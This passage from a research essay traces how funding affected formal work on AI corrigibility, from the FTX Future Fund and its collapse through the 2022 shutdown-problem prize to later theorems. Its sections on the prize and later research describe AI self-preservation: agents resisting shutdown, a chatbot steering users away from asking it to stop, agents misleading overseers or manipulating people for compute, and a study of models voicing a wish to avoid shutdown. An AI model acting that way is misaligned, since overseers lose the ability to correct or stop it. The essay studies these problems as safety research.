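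Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who set out at 20 to earn as much as he could to give away, and later co-founded FTX. His colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also contributed. The chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who at Open Philanthropy had investigated the first grants to MIRI and co-written the 2021 request for proposals. He worked with Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan, and Avital Balwit had joined them by the summer.

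When a forum user asked what the fund would add to Open Philanthropy, the staff replied that their work was highly continuous with Open Philanthropy's and their worldview was very similar, but that they wanted to test new ways of finding projects. If Open Philanthropy's staff had a blind spot about theory, the fund's staff may well have shared it, so the new methods were a theorist's best chance of funding.

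### How the fund chose its grants

The fund opened a call for applications on 28 February and closed it on 21 March. Individuals and academics could apply directly, but universities could add no more than 10% for overheads. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4%. The first reviewers scored applications out of ten. About a fifth scored 6 or more, and the fund accepted 18% of those, or roughly 61, so few of the successful applications had scored lower.

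Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the call had gone somewhat worse than they expected. It took about twice as much of their time as they had hoped, and most of the applications that interested them came from people already working in their areas or active in effective altruism. They often found proposals too vague, and preferred a first draft or a prototype to an abstract description. One commenter doubted that three weeks was long enough for outsiders with full-time jobs to work out a fundable idea. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, first heard of the fund in mid-April.

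The other method was regranting, in which the fund gave budgets to independent part-time grantmakers. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first group of 21. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund had set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial. A regrant went through four steps:

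1. A regrantor found a promising person or project and recommended a sum.
2. The fund's staff checked the recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community.
3. If they found no problem, they usually approved it within 72 hours.
4. The fund later paid the regrantor according to the volume and quality of the grants, partly by whether it chose to support the same projects again itself.

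The staff thought regranting worked better than the open call, and took less than half as much of their time per dollar. They judged that about 80% of the money had gone to grants they would probably have made without deferring to the regrantor. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June.

The fund kept the regrantors' names private. When a forum user asked for a list, Ryan Carey, who had published the 2017 counterexample to the Berkeley approach, answered that a public list would make the scheme easy to game and vulnerable to individual regrantors funding harmful projects. The secrecy disadvantaged people without contacts. After the open call closed, a self-funded researcher like Holtman had no application form and could not tell whom to approach.

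By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments, 76 of them in AI. The amounts below are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| Method | Grants | Total ($ million) | AI grants | AI total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 |

AI received about 15% of the money. Regrantors spent about a third of their funds on AI, while it made up about 7% of the grants that staff found themselves.

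The totals kept growing after June. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reaches its total by adding $160 million committed by the staff and $50 million from regrantors, as of 1 September. But the June total already included the regrants, so the $160 million may include them too, in which case the real total was nearer $160 million. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts the amount for AI safety alone at $30 million.

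### The search for corrigibility

The table lists the technical research grants of $200,000 or more, based on the fund's public list as of late July 2022 and a later statement by the Alignment Research Center. It leaves out grants for training, outreach and general support for organisations that run events.

| Recipient | Amount ($) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | 5,000,000 | A research assistant built on language models |
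| Lionel Levine, Cornell | 1,500,000 | Alignment theory |
| Alignment Research Center | 1,250,000 | Not specified |
| Anca Dragan, Berkeley | 800,000 | Learning what people value |
| Sergey Levine, Berkeley | 600,000 | Deception and persuasion by language models |
| Gabriel Recchia, Cambridge | 380,000 | Training models to find flaws in other models' arguments |
| Daniel Brown, Utah | 280,000 | Checking whether a system shares people's values |
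| Modeling Transformative AI Risks | 272,000 | A quantitative model of the risks |
| Inverse scaling prize | 250,000 | Tasks that larger language models do worse |
| Peter Hrosso | 230,000 | Language models that forecast |
| ALTER, for work with Vanessa Kosoy | 200,000 | Agent foundations |

No description on the public list contains the word "corrigibility" or refers to shutting an AI down. MIRI and the 2022 prize contest for proposals on the shutdown problem are not on the list either. One grant description mentions agent foundations. That grant was to pay a mathematician to work for one and a half to three years with Kosoy, who studies learning agents mathematically. This work is closer to highly reliable agent design than to the shutdown problem.

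The fund may have supported work on shutdown that does not appear in its published list. The list had 112 entries, fewer than half of the grants the fund had made by mid-June, and many of the missing grants were small. Some published descriptions mention only AI safety research, including the one for Thomas Kwa's three-month, $37,500 grant. The fund did not publish applications, so outsiders cannot tell whether it turned down a proposal on shutdown or never received one.

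Dragan's grant is better evidence of the researchers' own interests. She had co-written both of the Berkeley group's formal papers on corrigibility, and the open call let applicants choose their own subject. The grant paid her to develop algorithms that uncover what people's rewards depend on, so that AI systems can learn values that hold up in new situations. Applicants do try to guess what a funder wants, but Dragan was well placed to propose work on the off switch and proposed something else, as did her co-author Hadfield-Menell in his application to Open Philanthropy.

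The grant to Levine is the best evidence that the fund could have helped theory. The staff singled it out as an alignment project they might not have considered without the open call. It promised $1.5 million, nearly a third of the call's AI money, to a mathematics department. Including the grant for work with Kosoy, the fund promised $1.7 million to pure theory in about five months, slightly more than Open Philanthropy gave to purely theoretical groups other than MIRI from 2016 to 2022. The terms of Levine's grant would have allowed work on corrigibility, though none of the formal papers on the subject identified up to 2025 is his.

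### The collapse

By 8 November 2022, FTX had stopped its customers from withdrawing their money. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that the fund's whole team resigned on 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. They offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity. The charity Nonlinear, itself a grantee, announced emergency funding for people who had been counting on the money.

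Grantees who had already been paid might have to return the money. Bankruptcy law allows an estate to seek the return of some payments made up to two years before the filing, a period that covered the fund's entire existence. FTX had promised its foundation at least 1% of its fee income, but the grant money came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' deposits with the company's own funds, according to *FTX Examiner's Initial Report* (Cleary, 2024). Robert Cleary was the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court to review the investigations into FTX.

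The estate's lawyers gave Cleary a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies, including the fund's grants. They started with the largest and worked down until recovering a donation was likely to cost more than the donation itself. With another law firm, they contacted over 300 nonprofits that had together received more than $200 million. By the spring of 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 of them without going to court. It had also recovered $10 million that the foundation still held in bank accounts.

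One lawsuit named Beckstead along with Bankman-Fried, the foundation and others, but it concerned life-science companies, not AI research. The estate alleged that the foundation and a Bahamian company had spent more than $71 million of mixed funds on those companies. By May 2024 the estate had settled with every defendant except Bankman-Fried.

A lawyer at Open Philanthropy wrote in its *FTX Examiner Report* that many recipients of less than $50,000 had received letters asking for the money back. Grants of that size made up 119 of the fund's first 262 but totaled only about $2 million, so the claims could trouble many individuals while recovering very little for FTX's customers. The uncertainty continued into November 2024, when Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, counted more than thirty new lawsuits by the estate within a few days, several of them against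 nonprofits and political committees.

Some recipients decided to return the money. Stanford University planned to return its FTX gifts, which were largely for pandemic work and which Fortune (2023) put at about $5.5 million. Among the AI safety groups, the Alignment Research Center announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would set aside its whole $1.25 million grant and intended to return it, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The centre called this a particularly easy decision because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap.

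One of them was probably Open Philanthropy, which recommended exactly $1.25 million for the centre that month. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, also gave it about $2.2 million in 2022. The most prominent theoretical group among the Future Fund's grantees therefore lost little or nothing.

### FTX's stake in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried and his colleagues invested $500 million in Anthropic, a language-model company, far more than the fund put into all its AI grants. Anthropic announced the financing in April 2022, although The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* dates the investment to 2021. This was 25 times what the fund had spent on AI by mid-June and nearly 300 times the $1.7 million it promised to pure theory.

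FTX's founders received shares in Anthropic in return for their investment, so the collapse hurt the company less than it hurt the grantees. The estate asked nonprofits to return their money, but it could recover the investment by selling its shares, nearly 8% of the company, to other investors, so Anthropic kept the $500 million. After November 2022 the theorists and small projects no longer had the Future Fund as a funder.

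The investment made it easier for Anthropic to hire and train models, but nobody who wrote the early papers on shutdown is known to have joined the company.

### Dates and possible effects

Formal papers on corrigibility first stopped appearing in 2018. FTX was founded in 2019 and the fund opened in 2022, so neither can have caused the lull, but the fund might have ended it. For a few weeks, a mathematician with no employer and no standing in the field could ask for a salary to work on any question in AI safety and expect an answer within about two weeks. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals had covered only deep-learning systems.

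Such an offer would have needed time to produce theorems, and the fund lasted less than nine months. Formal papers on corrigibility began to appear again in 2023, after the fund had closed. None of the people who wrote them are on its public list. An unannounced grant may have contributed to a 2023 paper, but the revival seems to have happened without the fund's help.

The loss could still have delayed other theoretical work in 2023, and funders reported shortages. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) estimates that the collapse cut the money effective altruists had expected to have by several hundred million dollars a year. It projects that the movement's major funders would spend less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. It also cites John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, who thought that grantmaking in the field was now short of money. Two smaller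 grant programmes received 500 and 600 applications.

Much of the lost money had not yet been promised to anyone, and other funders replaced some of the rest. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's spending on AI safety at about $7 million in 2022, and in 2023 it came to about $30 million. The $23 million increase is about as much as the Future Fund had spent on AI by June 2022. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund tends to make medium to large grants to organisations, and a $250,000 grant to an established group does not help a lone theorist who needs six months' pay.

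That theorist would have had to turn to the Long-Term Future Fund, the small grantmaker that had supported Alex Turner's thesis. In September 2023 one of its managers, Linchuan Zhang, wrote that it would be $450,000 a month short over the next six months. At the $12,500 a month the Future Fund had paid Kwa, that money would have employed 36 researchers, more than a tenth of the technical field as McAleese had counted it a year earlier. This is an upper limit, because the Long-Term Future Fund also pays for work on other risks. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* attributes the gap partly to a change in the grantmaker's relationship with Open Philanthropy, so FTX was not the only cause.

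## The 2022 shutdown-problem prize and the work that followed

By 23 November 2022, twelve days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, AI Alignment Awards was offering a much smaller sum for work on corrigibility itself. It had announced two research contests with prizes of up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry, though it expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. One contest was about the shutdown problem, and the other was about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Most earlier funders had left researchers free to work on corrigibility or ignore it, so the shutdown contest is a rare test of what money could achieve when offered specifically for that problem.

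### The terms

The organisers asked how to ensure that powerful AI systems, which might resist being turned off, stay open to shutdown. They took the question from the 2015 paper, and anyone proposing a solution had to explain how it dealt with the difficulties raised there and how it might fail. Entrants could also define the problem more precisely, identify new obstacles, or work out what corrigibility means for systems trained by deep learning. The organisers mainly wanted to find people who had never done alignment research. They knew of only a handful of serious attempts at either of the problems they posed.

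Entries were about 500 words long, plus any supporting material. The organisers extended the deadline from 1 March to 1 May 2023. Four researchers screened the entries, then Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper, judged the best of them with Richard Ngo of OpenAI and John Wentworth.

The contest rules named Open Philanthropy as the funder. Open Philanthropy records a grant of $75,000 over 18 months for the shutdown contest, a figure it updated in January 2024, six months after the results. Its 2021 request for proposals had not included the shutdown problem.

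Some machine-learning researchers disliked the judging panel. One counted a single first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference between the four judges first announced. Sam Bowman, who was helping to run the inverse scaling prize, expected the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and an insular panel to look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. The organisers replied that they were not mainly trying to attract established researchers. The contest is therefore weak evidence of what experienced theorists would have done for the money.

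### The winning entries

The two contests drew 118 submissions. In July 2023, AI Alignment Awards announced seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, worth $61,000 in total. Four entries on the shutdown problem won $39,000 of that. It also announced five honorary mentions of $1,000 each but listed six recipients, four of them for corrigibility.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for two theorems that extended the 2015 theorems to a wider class of agents. Together they imply, roughly, that the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. An agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions, so Thornley looked for solutions by asking which assumption an agent could safely violate. Thorstad lists six in Thornley's published version, including that the agent's preferences do not depend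 on which other options are available. Thornley gave up completeness, the assumption that the agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Soares called the entry "a great start" but wanted it more condensed, with more about what happens when an agent violates the standard axioms of rational choice.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable-looking conditions conflict:

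- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action is better than another when shutdown happens and also better when it does not, the agent prefers it, whatever the chances of shutdown.

The proof uses a choice between four actions, as in this example:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
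|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Weak indifference requires the agent to prefer A to B and C to D. Sane pure bets requires it to prefer B to C and D to A. Together these preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can meet both conditions. An ordinary utility maximiser violates weak indifference. It prefers B to A, although A is better in both cases, because B makes shutdown less likely. The utility indifference of 2015 violates sane pure bets. It scores an action only by what happens if nobody presses the button, so it ranks A above D and ignores how much better D is after a shutdown. For the same reason, an indifferent agent neglects its button. Soares expected the result to be a useful test for proposed solutions, since anyone proposing one would have to state which condition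 it gives up.

The other two winning entries each received $6,000. One was the Anthropic study, entered by Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen, in which more training on human feedback made language models express a greater wish to avoid shutdown. They had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, and human raters agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Ngo thought the specific tests were limited but valued them as a start on automating such evaluations. Perez had advised the contest, so only his co-authors shared the money.

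Elliot Nelson proposed making shutdown valuable to the agent as a source of information. After a shutdown, overseers would correct the agent's beliefs about its goal and perhaps redeploy it. An agent unsure of its goal would then have a reason to accept shutdown, because it would expect its corrected successor to do better. That reason disappears if the agent becomes certain of its goal, which was also MIRI's objection to the Berkeley approach. Nelson added that an agent might mislead its overseers into believing it had changed its mind. Ngo noted that the proposal would probably need a way to read the hidden beliefs of powerful models, but considered it a step towards describing an agent's incentives across modifications.

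The best entry won less than a sixth of the maximum prize, which suggests that no entrant had a nearly complete solution. But entrants had months at most, with no assurance of being paid, so the contest mostly collected ideas that people already had or could develop in their spare time. The Anthropic study came from paid work that had started before the contest. The awards for corrigibility totalled about $43,000, enough to employ one researcher for three and a half months at the rate the Future Fund paid Thomas Kwa. In 2016 Soares had imagined prizes totalling $5 million. An offer on that scale, or several years' salary, might have produced work too substantial for a 500-word entry.

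### Holtman's objection

Koen Holtman, who wrote all the identified formal corrigibility papers from 2018 to 2021, welcomed the contest as an attempt to bring people to a subject on which almost nobody was working. But he thought its 500-word format made it an essay contest, and he associated Soares and Wentworth with the minority view that alignment needs a scientific revolution. He offered to join the panel.

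Holtman also disputed the premise. He considered the technical problem of corrigibility mostly solved, even for AI with broadly human abilities, and said the open problem was how to use policy to force companies to adopt the methods when doing so costs them money. The organiser who replied asked for links to the strongest proposals and invited Holtman to write in about judging, but did not argue the point. Holtman was not among the final judges.

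Other readers were more sceptical. One thought Holtman might have solved a toy version of the problem that MIRI had failed to solve, but doubted that this would make a real system corrigible, because the hard part is knowing what kind of agent a training process produces. Another argued that any AI able to do things people cannot must search for ways to reach a goal, and that a solution has to work despite that search. Holtman replied that any estimate of the difficulty is speculation until such a system exists, and that he was optimistic partly because he expected regulators to ban the most dangerous designs.

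He also revised his diagnosis of the 2015 failure, which in 2019 he had partly blamed on a model in which nothing in the world can change how the agent makes decisions. He now thought the main mistake was calculating the compensating term with a conditional probability instead of a counterfactual. In the coin-toss example, conditioning on an unpressed button makes the plan to press it on tails worth 10. If the agent instead imagines someone holding the button up whatever the coin does, heads and tails remain equally likely and the plan is worth 5, the same as watching the coin.

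Jessica Taylor had proposed a method of this kind, causal indifference, in 2016. According to Carey and Everitt, it also gives an agent reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building helpers that would resist it, but no reason to keep people properly informed. They wrote in May 2023 that nobody had yet found an algorithm that makes a system accept correction across plausible toy examples, and they included Holtman's 2020 paper among the indifference methods. Both already knew his work well, which gives their disagreement with him more weight. Much of that disagreement is over the definition of a solution. Holtman counted a method as a solution if it met the formal requirements under its stated assumptions, whereas Carey and Everitt wanted a guarantee that the person in charge would not be harmed.

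Holtman did obtain funding soon afterwards. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $269,000 for the general support of Holtman Systems Research, in a round financed by Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. The list was public by 30 April 2023, when Austin (2023) shared it in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*. The six recommenders used a system designed to favour projects that at least one of them was excited about, so the grant does not mean that most of them agreed with Holtman about corrigibility. The grant was six times the contest's total payment for corrigibility entries and came about two years after the last of his three papers.

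### Shutdown instructability

Ryan Carey, by then at Oxford, and Tom Everitt of DeepMind changed the question from what an agent wants to what happens to the person overseeing it. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might steer a conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when asked. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

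1. **Obedience.** The agent, including any helpers it has built, shuts down whenever the person asks.
2. **Vigilance.** The agent makes sure that the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, stopping would be better than continuing.
3. **Caution.** Stopping the agent never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level of zero. Carey's example of a violation is an agent that juggles dynamite and would cause a disaster if switched off.

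Such an agent provably benefits its user. Vigilance means that the person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and obedience means that the agent then stops. The outcome is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which caution makes worth at least zero. Suppose the chatbot's user is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from more conversation, and stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that leaves the user's judgement alone and obeys gives an average of 0.5.

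The conditions leave some manipulation possible. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate someone into giving it more computing power, as long as the person was still better off overall. But Carey and Everitt also prove that any agent that fails on obedience or vigilance would obstruct some possible human goals arbitrarily badly. An agent that meets the conditions is hard to build because it has to know when a person is well enough informed to be vigilant. It is not known who funded the research besides the authors' employers. Carey and Everitt published the paper in May 2023, two months before the prizes, and Carey recommended it in a comment on the winners' announcement.

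### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley's proposed solution relies on the difference between indifference and a preferential gap. An agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer either one as soon as it gets slightly better, so the compensating bonus of 2015 has to be exactly right. An agent with a preferential gap also has no preference between the options, but it still has none when one of them gets slightly better.

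Thornley wants agents to have such gaps between any two futures with different shutdown times. An agent might prefer five coins to three if shutdown comes at noon either way, yet have no preference between five coins with shutdown at noon and six with shutdown at one o'clock. It would then have no reason to give up coins to delay shutdown by an hour. To train such an agent, a developer would place it in the same environment many times and reward it for dividing its choices evenly between the shorter and longer futures.

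Gaps between definite futures do not determine how an agent should choose between gambles on when shutdown will come, so Thornley added further principles to keep the agent from shifting the odds. He acknowledged that it might be hard to train a general enough aversion to managing the news, the flaw in the coin-toss example, and that an agent might lose its gaps as it became more capable. He published the theorems in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Biyani and colleagues, including Thornley, cite two later papers in which he develops the proposal, one written with four co-authors and presented at a safety conference in 2025. The prize did not pay for the theorems but may have helped him continue, and no other funder of these papers is known.

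Other theorists have taken up incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which a person tells a machine their preferences, and each possible act includes an instruction to shut down or carry on. The machine could change that instruction to block its own shutdown or cause it. One of the paper's conditions is that preferences about tasks and preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other. With non-Archimedean utilities, some values outrank others so completely that no amount of the lesser can make up for a loss of the greater.

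### Provable corrigibility

Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University used a similar ranking in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). He proved that an agent maximising a single stream of reward cannot meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a broad class. He therefore gave the agent five separate scores, which cover, in order of importance, deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

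The agent adds the scores, but their weights are far enough apart that the lower ones cannot outweigh the higher. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 on deference and acting without it scores −1, so acting without approval loses 2 × 10 = 20 points. The agent could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task, so it waits. Nayebi proved that for a single decision the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. By Carey and Everitt's theorem, the agent also benefits the person on average if the person is vigilant and stopping is safe.

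He extended the proof to agents that act over many rounds and create copies, which must inherit the same scores. If the learned scores and the agent's planning are slightly wrong, the probability of a violation is at most some multiple of the error. But the conditions for this theorem are severe. Each safety margin between the weights must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is greater than the sum of the first four weights and γ is the discount factor, the value to the agent of a reward next round relative to the same reward now. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight and therefore less than a quarter of M, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The multiple also grows fast with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1, one of its factors is 11,111 for five rounds and over a billion for ten.

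As stated, the theorem covers only agents that care almost entirely about the present moment. It does not apply to agents that plan far ahead, which have the most reason to avoid shutdown. The result for a single decision does not have this limitation.

Nayebi also considered an attacker who rewrites the agent. No program can determine, for every altered agent, whether it will ever break the rules, but a program can efficiently check whether it will do so within a fixed number of steps. He cautioned that the framework is not ready to use on current language models, because developers would still have to find ways of learning the five scores. In the version he presented in January 2026, he thanks three funders: the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a biomedical research foundation; the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund; and the Foresight Institute. Of the formal results published since 2023,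 his have the clearest record of outside grants, though the acknowledgement does not show that any of the three funders asked for work on corrigibility.

### The order of work and money

| Work | First public | Money known | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman's three papers | 2019 to 2021 | $269,000 in 2023 | Work first |
| Carey and Everitt | May 2023 | Employers only | No grant known |
| Thornley's theorems | Contest entry, by May 2023 | $16,000 in July 2023 | Work first |
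| Nayebi | July 2025 | Three funders | Grants probably first |
| Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* | 2025 | $20,000 in 2026 | Work first |

Grants and prizes that mention corrigibility, or that went to people known for working on it, usually came after the work. The effect of salaries is harder to judge. Carey, Everitt and Thornley all had institutional support when they published, and a post that lets a researcher choose the subject may do more for an obscure topic than a small grant. Holtman, however, did his work without such a post.

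The grant to Rubi Hudson came from the new Corrigibility Research Fund (2026), which promised at least $200,000 for the year, about half in grants and half in prizes. The fund followed a discussion about the neglect of alignment research between the donor, Peter McCluskey, and Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who manages the fund unpaid. Its prizes go to finished work and require no application, because Harms thinks results are easier to judge than promises. He had missed Hudson's paper when it came out. He gave the $20,000 to Hudson's new research group partly to encourage larger funders.

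More than 100 people applied in the first round, requesting about $2.5 million in total, and Corrigibility Research Fund made eight grants totalling $132,000. Only one was mainly for mathematics. It gave Xuanyi Wang, a philosophy graduate in Beijing, and Shuo Li Liu, an economist at Princeton, $20,000 to spend eight weeks trying to formalise corrigibility and check their proofs by computer.

In the Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms names formalising corrigibility in mathematics as one of three promising directions that almost nobody proposed. Money and a sympathetic judge therefore did not attract many theorists within one summer. The fund may have put some off by warning in its terms that it was unlikely to pay for theory too esoteric to interest people making decisions about real systems.
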